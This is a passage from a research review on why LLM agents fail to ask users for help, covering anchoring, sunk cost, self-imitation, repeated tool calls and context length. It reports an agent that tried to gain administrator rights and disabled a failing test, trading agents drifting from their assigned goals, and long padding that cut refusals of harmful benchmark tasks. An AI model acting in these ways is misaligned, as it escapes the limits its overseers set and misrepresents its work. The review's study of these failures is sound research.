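*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to the tests in the table above. Xiao and Yu wrote 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with about 20 to 30 short documents and a question with a known answer, and had ten models search them with real tools. Most of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, date from 2026, though newer versions have since replaced several.

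In the anchoring test, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. In the sunk-cost test, Xiao and Yu added ten searches along a dead end to the agent's record, as if it had made them itself, and gave it 12 more tool calls. The agent could change course by running a different search, so switching took little effort. Other runs began with ten searches of matching length about unrelated documents, to separate the effect of the dead end from that of a longer context.

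| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first (points) | Fall in changes of course after a dead end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

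The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety filter blocked the invented histories and too many of its answers in the anchoring test were empty.

Eight of the nine models changed course less often after the dead end than after the unrelated searches, so something other than context length caused the difference. The effect was mostly small. After ten wasted searches, Claude Opus 5 still changed course in 85% of runs. The prompt also told agents to continue from where they had left off, and some may have been following that instruction.

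A model prone to anchoring did not necessarily persist in a dead end. MiniMax M2.5 was the most affected by the order of the results but was not affected by the dead end, while GLM-5 showed the reverse pattern. A single "commitment" score for each model would hide this difference.

Xiao and Yu also tested for a true sunk-cost effect. They summarised the dead-end searches in a few lines and described them either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's notes. No model showed a statistically significant difference between the two. Qwen3-Next, if anything, changed course less when the work was described as someone else's. This evidence is limited because the margins of error suggest that several models changed course in nearly every run under either description, which leaves little room for a difference. Still, the result suggests that the content of the record, rather than attachment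 to their own effort, holds agents back.

The anchoring test is also relevant to help-seeking. Agents had only three tool calls, enough to search once and open both documents, so they often had one source for each answer and no good way to choose between them. The honest response was to report the conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8%. The order of the documents strongly affected which answer the agents picked, but it changed the share of runs in which they declined to choose by at most 7 points.

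Agents can also become anchored because they stop looking for more information. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs in which it never opened the right document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document, but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of the runs in which it did. An agent like Opus 5 needs a reason to check the second date column, while one like Sol needs a reason to ask the user when the two columns conflict.

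In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The share of GPT-5.6 Luna's searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of its runs that turned up documents supporting the right answer fell from 76% to 21%. Its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The same could happen to the agent writing the report. If all its searches mention "January–March", they are unlikely to bring up a memo about the fiscal year.

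A user's suggestion differs from the agent's own plan, though, because a model may simply trust the user. When Xiao and Yu had agents state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by less than 10 points in either direction. Those guesses were about invented people, so the agents had little reason to believe them. Claude Opus 5 and both Sonnet models lost no detectable accuracy even when the wrong guess came from the user.

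### Whether past effort counts

Many researchers expect language models to have picked up the human sunk-cost effect from their training text. *CogBias* (2026) lists it as a risk when companies use models to manage projects or investments, and cites earlier work in which models recommended continuing a failing project when the prompt mentioned money already spent. Direct tests of the effect have given much less clear results.

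In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) studied escalation of commitment, which means investing more in a failing choice because of what one has already put in. They ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. In the basic version, the model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then received that division's results for the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first choice.

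When the first choice had gone badly, the model gave the chosen division $4.65 million on average if the choice had been its own and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. When the choice had gone well, it gave about $14 million in both cases. People in the original experiment instead invested the most when their own choice had failed. The small gap between the model's two averages after a bad outcome may not reflect responsibility alone, because the responsible executive's prompt also included a warning that its job depended on sound judgment. Either way, these results show no sign that the model put extra money into a division because its earlier choice had failed.

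Escalation did appear in two other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one of them had the final say. The 99.2% figure is hard to rely on, however, because the paper's averages for this experiment don't add up. The two groups were almost the same size and put 99% and 46% of the money into one division, which should give about 73% overall, but the paper reports 49%.

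In the other setting, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model allocated 69% of a $50 million budget to that division. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these pressures. The executive also held stock options tied to the division, a reason to support it unrelated to past effort. The result may show only that the model plays an assigned role well.

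Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b, whether or not the prompt named the effect, and in both textbook and newly invented stories. In people, having already invested raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose also notes that an earlier test of eight models found weak to negligible effects. All these tests used decisions in short stories, where the model had done no work of its own, so they are weaker evidence about a 30-step run than Xiao and Yu's searches. But in both kinds of test, effort as such seems to matter little.

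People also persist more when a failing project seems nearly finished. Barkett and colleagues attribute this finding to a 1993 paper by Conlon and Garland. If agents behaved the same way, they would ask for help less often as the report neared completion, even in a short run. Neither Barkett and colleagues nor Xiao and Yu varied how finished the work looked, so their results can't show whether agents behave this way.

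### Carrying on when only a person can help

None of these experiments gave the agent someone to ask. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It took 102 code repairs that agents could normally complete and added obstacles to the environment, some of which only a person could remove, such as a source folder that the agent wasn't allowed to change. Across eight models and 19,371 runs, it marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck.

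In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent at some point had evidence that it needed it, on average around step 7 or 8 of a possible 80. Yet about a third of the runs continued until they ran out of steps. In one, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5, but it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, and disabled the failing test.

Most of this apparently stubborn commitment to the task disappeared when Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. An agent attached to its plan would have ignored the tool, as Qwen3-Coder-30B mostly did. The other models seem to have carried on largely because they had no obvious way to stop without failing the task.

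A locked folder is easier to notice than the gap in the quarterly report, but even repeated failure doesn't always make an agent change its plan. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of interchangeable tools and changed which group worked without warning. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite called none of the working tools in 57% of turns, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly called several groups at once, so it coped more by hedging than by switching. The agent preparing the quarterly report could also hedge by making both versions of the table, though this would take extra work.

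### Blocking a commitment or undoing it

A harness can also step in before an agent commits. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, did this for agents that search the web and write research reports. Their system, DeepRewind, keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, assumptions and drafts, with links showing which depend on which. When the agent is about to accept a conclusion, another language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far accepting it would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary evidence it would push aside, and how much work it would take to undo. It also estimates the chance that later research would expose a mistake. The system then computes

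risk = average of the three estimates × (1 − chance of exposing a mistake)

and blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35.

Suppose the agent is about to settle on calendar quarters, and the estimates are 0.9 for narrowing, 0.3 for contrary evidence and 0.9 for the work of undoing the choice, which average 0.7. If later steps have only a 20% chance of revealing a mistake, the risk is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and DeepRewind blocks the choice. If the agent is due to open last year's report soon and the chance is 60%, the risk is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the agent can go ahead.

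DeepRewind also withdraws a conclusion it has already accepted if strong new evidence contradicts it. It then marks whatever depended on that conclusion as out of date, but keeps findings that have other support. Abaskohi and colleagues tested each part separately, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the research agent.

| Version | Accepted conclusions that later evidence contradicted | Expected findings that appeared in the report |
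|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Undoing only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

The first column is bound to favour blocking, because it counts a contradicted conclusion even if the system later withdraws it. The share of expected findings is a fairer comparison. Blocking alone raised it by 2.8 points, and undoing alone raised it by 1.6. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the full system raised it by 3.6 points on average.

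When Abaskohi and colleagues made the original agent begin from the least plausible of five alternatives, later evidence contradicted 46.4% of its conclusions, compared with 24.0% when it began from the most plausible. This difference is consistent with anchoring, but an agent that starts from a poor hypothesis will also meet more contrary evidence simply because it is wrong more often.

Coding agents seem to benefit from similar checks. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model list what an agent should inspect before each kind of edit, such as the functions that call the one being changed. Their system blocked each edit until those inspections were on record. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real code repairs, this raised the success rate by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points for two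 models in two harnesses and slightly reduced token use.

Both systems respond to a blocked action by letting the agent investigate further, which doesn't help when only the user knows the answer. The block would be a good moment to ask the user, but neither system includes a person who could reply.

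## How an agent's own earlier actions shape the next one

Suppose the agent reaches the euro sales at step 14 of the quarterly report without having asked the user anything, so its record contains only queries and file reads. According to the self-imitation account, that record makes the agent most likely to continue the pattern with another tool call instead of a question, even if it has no plan to defend and its early doubts are still in the context.

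Nobody seems to have tested whether agents ask for help less often because the records of their earlier actions contain no questions. The evidence comes instead from agents that repeat tool calls, and from experiments in which researchers edited a model's past replies or replaced them with another model's.

### Why models continue a pattern

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, where patterns tend to continue. In a log with 14 database queries in a row, the next entry is usually another query. Developers rely on the model's tendency to continue patterns when they put a few worked examples in a prompt so that it will treat a new case the same way. An agent's context also contains a long series of examples, which the agent wrote itself.

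In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) connects the habit to two findings from 2022. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, components of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If "Q1" was followed by "January–March" earlier in the context, an induction head makes the model more likely to write "January–March" after the next "Q1". Jin Xu and colleagues found that the more often a sentence has appeared in a text, the more likely the model is to write it again. Models also have components that suppress copying, so they don't always repeat earlier text.

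Both findings are about exact wording, and an agent writing a report rarely writes the same query 14 times. Self-imitation would crowd out questions only if the agent also copied the kind of action it had taken. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found a sign of this looser copying. When an agent wrote a new reply, each token gave extra attention to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies, even when the replies differed. As the context grew, the share of attention going to the agent's own replies rose and the share going to user messages stayed about the same. The share fell for the system prompt, where a developer would normally put an instruction to ask for help.

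Wan and colleagues also tried removing the agent's earlier rounds, because attention patterns don't prove that agents imitate themselves. Whenever the history reached 12 rounds, they deleted all but the latest. Across eight simulated environments, including mazes and an online shop, the average score rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o mini. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds didn't help further, which suggests that the agents gained from losing the old text. But that text contained mistakes and stale results as well as past actions, so the gain may not come only from reduced self-imitation. Both models are also small or old.

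### Repeating a call that has just failed

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the agent will then avoid the same mistake. Gumaan tested whether this makes the same call less likely, using six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with twelve tools and on short programs to repair. Gumaan created the failing calls by taking the correct call at some point in a run and breaking it, for example by dropping a required argument or misspelling the tool's name.

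For each spoiled call, three probabilities matter:

- P₀ is the chance that the model writes exactly this call before the call appears in its context.
- P_N is the chance once the context shows the call followed by a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded."
- P_E is the chance once the context shows the call followed by its real error message.

The corrective gain is how much the failure record lowers the chance of a repeat, on a logarithmic scale:

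corrective gain = log P₀ − log P_E

It is positive if the record does its job and negative if it makes the agent more likely to repeat the call. The neutral reply lets Gumaan split the change into a part due to the call's mere presence and a part due to the news that it failed:

surface-form part = log P_N − log P₀

meaning part = log P_E − log P_N

The two parts add up to the negative of the corrective gain. If the models understood the error and acted on it, the meaning part would be strongly negative.

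The gain was negative for all six models. On the office tasks it averaged −17.4, or about −1 per token of the call, which nearly triples the odds of each token. The surface-form part accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4, or 83%. The meaning part was small and, on these tasks, also raised the odds of the call, perhaps because the error messages repeated the names of the faulty tool and argument. On the program repairs, the meaning part slightly lowered those odds, so the models did respond somewhat to the errors, but copying had a larger effect.

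Gumaan also expressed the result as a choice among four calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models wrote their most likely text, they repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases on average, up from none. The rate ranged from 43% in the smallest model to zero in two of the others.

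Several variations support the idea that the wording of a faulty call leads the agent to repeat it. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had almost no effect, while quoting the faulty call in the message made a repeat more likely. Repeats also became more likely after the same call failed a second and a third time, as the older work on repeated sentences would predict.

The best remedy in these measurements was to remove the wording of the failed call. Gumaan replaced the call with a short harness-generated description, such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted", which removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the quality of the description doesn't explain the improvement.

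Results were less tidy when one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own actions on 24 office tasks of up to six steps each.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31% | 10 |
| Kept both and told the agent not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 14 |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8 |
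| Kept both and blocked the model from writing the call again | 8% | 10 |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 8 |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option. It restored the context that had produced the mistake, and because the model always wrote the most likely text, it made the same mistake again. Describing the failure roughly halved the number of repeated mistakes, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. It didn't help the agent solve more tasks.

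None of this shows that a current agent would do the same. The models are tiny, and within each family the larger one copied less. A straight line through the six results would put the end of the effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. The measurement also covers only the copying of one specific call, so it doesn't show whether agents ask fewer questions. A stuck agent that keeps retrying a call isn't asking for help at that moment, but the agent with the euro sales isn't stuck, and it can write a different query at every step without ever asking.

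### Repeated calls in larger agents

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in bigger models and longer runs. It defines a loop as an agent repeating an earlier tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result. The main test was CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The table gives the share of runs with at least one loop, first when the agent kept its full history and then when the harness summarised older steps.

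| Model | Full history | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 47.1% |

(The second Gemini figure covers only runs long enough to trigger a summary.) Looping is common in models many times larger than Gumaan's, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro looped. It failed in 48% of the runs where it looped and 12% of its other runs, although hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.

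Chen and colleagues took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This is evidence against the idea that agents loop mainly because they copy their own records, since erasing a call should then make a repeat less likely.

This result is compatible with Gumaan's because the calls were different. Gumaan's models had little inclination to write the spoiled calls, so seeing them could only make the models more likely to write them. In CodeGym, the agents had picked the calls themselves. Chen and colleagues measured how inclined the agent was to make such calls at 150 points where Qwen3-8B went on to loop. Given the history from before the call's first run, the agent chose the call in 73.7% of samples. Right after the first run, it chose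 the call again in only 4.9%. By the point of the loop, the rate had risen to 16.5%, and deleting the record of the call there raised it to 53.3%. When the agent was already inclined to make a call, the record mostly reminded it that the call was done.

The rise from 4.9% to 16.5% is consistent with the reminder weakening as more text accumulated, but some of the rise comes from Chen and colleagues choosing these points because the agent looped there. The agent also took account of whether a repeat made sense. At 80 other points, where the same call had earlier returned a different result, the record lowered the rate only from 68.4% to 51.7%.

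Some loops look like habit. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Chen and colleagues therefore used the agent's own runs to train it not to loop. They paired each looping action with the first different, non-looping action later in the same run, and trained the model to prefer the later one. With 8,000 such pairs, the loop rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and its runs shortened from 15 steps to about 5. It solved about as many tasks as before (25.9%, up from 25.1%), while the share solved by Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

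Training reduced looping partly by making the agent stop sooner. At 250 points where the agent had looped, the untrained model declared the task finished 3.6% of the time and the trained model 24.0%. CodeGym's tools let an agent observe, act and finish, but not ask anyone a question. If an agent is missing an exchange rate, finishing early with a guess is hardly better than running the same query five times.

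### A toy model of asking

Repeated calls and missing questions would have a common cause if an agent's next kind of action depended on the mix of kinds already in its record. A toy model, with invented numbers and no study behind it, makes that idea precise:

P(ask) = (a·p + k) / (a + n)

Here p is the rate at which the agent would ask with no past actions, n is the number of past actions, and k is how many of those were questions. A larger weight a keeps the chance of asking closer to p, and a = 10 gives p as much weight as ten past actions. For p = 0.2 and a = 10, the chance of asking at the next step is as follows.

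| Past actions | No past question | One past question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The column for no past question gives the ask hazard, the chance that an agent asks at a given step if it hasn't asked before, and it falls from the first step. In the 300 office sessions that Gulati and colleagues recorded, the hazard rose at first and peaked in the second quarter of the run. Self-imitation therefore can't fully explain the pattern in those sessions. At most, it could add to the fall after the peak.

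The size of the fall depends heavily on a. If training had given the agent a habit so firm that a = 1,000, its chance of asking would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19 after 40 actions. The model's prediction for current agents therefore depends on how much weight they give to their own records compared with what they learned in training.

Unlike dilution and plan commitment, it also predicts that an early question makes later ones more likely. In the table, one past question raises the chance of asking after 40 actions by half. For an agent that rarely asks (p = 0.01), one question raises the chance from 0.2% to 2.2%, an elevenfold increase. Similarly, the models in Gamage's trials kept including the required incident number because every earlier reply contained it.

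An early question could just as plausibly make later ones less frequent, because the agent doesn't need to repeat a question that has been answered. The CodeGym agents similarly seldom repeated a call once its result was in the record. But an answer only removes the need to ask about the information it provides, so a fair test needs two unrelated gaps in what the agent knows.

Researchers could run the quarterly report with the euro sales at step 14 and change only how the agent learns about the quarter.

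| How the agent learns the quarter | What its record shows at step 14 |
|---|---|
| The request states it | No question, and no sign that anyone is there to reply |
| The user volunteers it at step 2 | No question, but an attentive user |
| The agent asks at step 2 and the user answers | One question and an attentive user |

If an answer only removes the reason for the question it answers, the agent should ask about the exchange rate equally often in all three versions, because the quarter is settled in each. If it asks more often when the quarter was volunteered than when the request was complete, it has learned that someone is listening. Only a further rise in the last version, where the agent itself asked about the quarter, would point to self-imitation. The researchers would have to write that step-2 question into the record themselves, because comparing runs in which the agent happened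 to ask with runs in which it didn't would mostly compare agents that were inclined to ask with agents that weren't.

### What happens when researchers change the record

The closest thing to this test is a study of refusals, which resemble asking for help in one respect, since the model stops instead of doing what the user requested. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three models with downloadable weights long series of requests that models often refuse, and measured whether each refusal made the next one more likely. On one set of requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% after complying. On another set, the rates were 89% and 30%.

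Those gaps of nearly 60 points overstate the effect of the record. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that refuses one request has good reason to refuse a similar one. When they held the request fixed and varied only whether the model had refused just before, the gap was 17 points on the first set and 5 on the second. They ran that check only on Llama 3.1 8B, so the two comparisons don't match exactly, but a real but modest effect seems to remain.

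Persistence also weakened sharply when the topics of the conversation were shuffled, and the latest turn mattered more than earlier ones. The toy model gives every past action the same weight, so it may overstate how much a question at step 2 would affect step 14, after a dozen queries on another matter. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, showed persistence in some behaviours, such as going along with a user's correct suggestion, and almost none in others. Simhi and colleagues couldn't test refusals in these two models because of filters outside the models.

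*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The experiment resembles an information gap in that the user reveals the request piece by piece and the model replies before it knows everything. Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five models and six kinds of task.

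Shorter contexts didn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, the improvement was 0.069 with the one-word replacement and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. So the content of a model's past replies matters, at least a little. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single reply made no difference to the final score 58% of the time, though nearly two thirds of the conversations contained at least one reply that the model would have been better off without. Those replies may have done harm by stating early guesses as facts, which is more like dropping a hedge than repeating an earlier kind of action.

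The earlier actions in an agent's history can also come from a different model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents trade stocks in a simulation with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o mini gave in to the pressure, but the newer models almost never did. The newer models then continued for ten steps from a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

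Imitation is only one explanation for this. The newer models inherited a portfolio as well as a record, and in a related test most of them invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks already there, which looks more like leaving finished work alone than imitation. In a further test, Menon and colleagues had each agent pursue profit itself for 15 steps, instead of giving it another model's record, and then changed its goal to low emissions in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept chasing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

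Models varied just as much in *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026). Under a neutral prompt, several flagship models didn't continue a pattern of past actions that the researcher had inserted, while others often did. In the toy model, this means that *a* varies a great deal between AI models. A result from one model is therefore little evidence about the rest, and self-imitation may be too weak to matter for some current agents.

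A capable model can also rescue a run that has gone badly. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a weaker model start on a code repair, then switched to a stronger one partway through without telling it that another model had written the earlier steps. In one example, the stronger model found and fixed a bug that the weaker one had failed to find in 29 turns. The researchers trained only on runs whose finished repairs passed tests. This one example doesn't show how often such a rescue works.

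Lauffer and colleagues also found that a model can pick up habits from the run records it is trained on. Some runs that ended in a correct repair contained long stretches of nearly identical actions, usually reading a file chunk by chunk. Training on those runs made the model worse, so they filtered out runs with the same action three times in a row or 20 file reads in a row. The filter had no rule for runs in which the agent should have asked a question and didn't, and a test of the finished code wouldn't catch those runs if the agent guessed right.

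## Steps, context length or progress: telling the three apart

Of the proposed causes, dilution should make agents ask less as the context gets longer, plan commitment as the task nears completion, and self-imitation as past actions accumulate. Knowing which of these a decline follows would therefore be good evidence about its cause.

### Why ordinary runs can't separate them

Suppose an agent writes a report in 40 steps, and each step adds 1,500 tokens to the context and completes a fortieth of the work. At step 20 the context holds 30,000 tokens and the report is half done. If the agent is half as likely to ask for help at that point as it was at the start, step count, context length and progress explain the drop equally well. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

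Some experiments have the same problem. In one part of their stock-trading study, Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had pursued a temporary goal and was then supposed to return to its main one. When the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning consistently got back to the main goal within ten steps. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. But the longer phase also left more text and presumably a larger portfolio to undo, so we can't tell whether the extra steps, the text or the portfolio made it harder to return to the main goal.

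Steps, context length and progress rise together less regularly in real runs than in my 40-step report, so in principle a statistician could use the irregular runs to separate their effects. But the irregularities come from the tasks. Runs with many steps and little progress are often attempts at hard tasks, which may contain more gaps, and by then the agents most likely to ask are no longer being counted.

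Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, use run length as a stand-in for difficulty. They tested 17 model configurations on 108 office and technical tasks, such as running students' homework programs and entering the grades. They sorted the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns the models took. Success rates were generally lower in the groups with more turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group.

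Run length also depends on the model. On the same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 8.3 turns on average and succeeded 3.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 20.2 turns and succeeded 38.6% of the time. A run may therefore be short because the task was easy or because the agent gave up. In a chart that pools several models, most of the late steps come from the models that tend to run longest.

Gulati and colleagues give each position as a share of the run, which hides the difference between steps, context length and progress. Their tasks take from 1 to 121 actions when nothing is missing, so "halfway" is step 4 in an eight-step run and about step 60 in the longest.

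Two invented agents illustrate how this affects a trend. Agent A has a 10% chance of asking for help at each of its first ten steps and a 2% chance at each later step, however much work is left. Agent B has a 10% chance per step during the first half of the work and a 2% chance per step during the second half, however many steps the work takes. Each agent does some runs of 8 steps and some of 120.

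| Position | Agent A, 8 steps | Agent A, 120 steps | Agent A, average | Agent B, 8 steps | Agent B, 120 steps | Agent B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 10% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% of the run | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The averages assume equal numbers of short and long runs still in the count. Agent A is one-fifth as likely to ask after step 10 as before it, yet its average on the percentage scale is the same at both positions. Charting against step number would mislead in the other direction, because Agent B's average would dip at steps 5 to 8, when the short runs are in their second half, and return to 10% once those runs had ended. Reporting both step number and percentage of the run completed would avoid the problem.

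### Adding text without adding steps

The simplest way to lengthen a context without adding steps is to insert a block of text. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) does this with AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and harmful jobs, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it, along with harmless jobs for comparison. The researchers chose the versions with detailed instructions, so that agents wouldn't fail for lack of a plan, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the request. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the topic, or descriptions of other tasks.

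The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the request.

| Model | Refusals of harmful jobs as padding grew | Performance on harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
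| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Both figures for Grok 4 Fast come from the same paper, whose abstract gives 10% while the main text describes a rate "half as high". With either figure, refusals moved in opposite directions in GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast, so a longer context evidently has no uniform effect on agents' willingness to stop.

At the longest context lengths, the agents may have been failing at tasks generally. An agent that can no longer do a harmless job isn't making a considered choice about a harmful one, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For Grok 4 Fast, the range between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens is more useful, because its refusals were already falling there but its performance on harmless jobs had not yet collapsed.

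The kind and position of the padding mattered too. GPT-4.1 nano scored higher with fiction or factual text than with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast got worse faster when the padding came after the request, which is where tool results accumulate in an ordinary run.

Refusals are an imperfect stand-in for questions, because the reason to refuse is usually in the request from the start and the agent doesn't need an answer to continue. Most refusals in this study came before the agent had done anything, though a longer context raised the share that came after at least one tool call, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The study is decent evidence that context length alone can change how readily an agent stops, but poor evidence about whether a longer context makes agents ask more or fewer questions. Newer models have also replaced all four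 that it tested.

Blander padding had less effect in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. Agents pursued a temporary goal, such as profit, for up to 32 steps before they had to return to cutting emissions. In one variation, the researchers replaced this temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents drifted from the original goal much less than after the real phase. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell its old stocks.

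A model can probably ignore a repeated token more easily than real tool results, so this doesn't rule out dilution. The result is also compatible with Gamage's finding that rule-breaking rose with tokens rather than turns, if the content of the added text matters more than its length.

### Adding steps

The best-known evidence on the number of turns comes from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built 1,864 conversations, across 76 scenarios, in which a model decides whether to call a tool again. In a typical one, the user books a flight, discusses something else, and then asks whether the booking went through. The model can check again or answer from the existing context. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear human preference.

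Averaged over 18 models, the share of cases in which the model called a tool rose from short conversations (up to 7 turns) to medium ones (8 to 12) to long ones (13 or more), whether or not the messages had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign that earlier information is out of date.

Clock time also grows during a run, along with steps, context length and progress, so an appendix separates it from conversation length. It compares only cases in which the wait before the last question averaged three minutes, and then only cases in which it averaged three days. Tool calls became more frequent with length in both sets, so elapsed time does not explain the increase.

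But the appendix doesn't separate the number of turns from the amount of text or the kind of conversation. In some scenarios, the user makes several bookings until none are left and then asks for one more. These conversations need more turns than ones where the user just repeats a question, and their final request may call for a tool more often. The longer conversations also contain more past tool calls, so self-imitation would produce the same rise.

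Even if more turns do cause models to call tools more often, this could make them either less or more likely to ask for help. They may keep running queries when they should ask the user, but ask_user is also a tool, so they could also ask more questions. The models in these conversations could only check or answer, and had no way to ask a person.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps and the amount of text more deliberately, but it measured task success rather than requests for help. Nine mostly older models had to carry out a sequence of 2 to 32 operations, such as keeping several account balances up to date. They received the operations in one of three ways.

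| How the model received the operations | Fall in the odds of success each time the number of operations doubled |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 36% |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | 50% |
| All in a single prompt | 33% |

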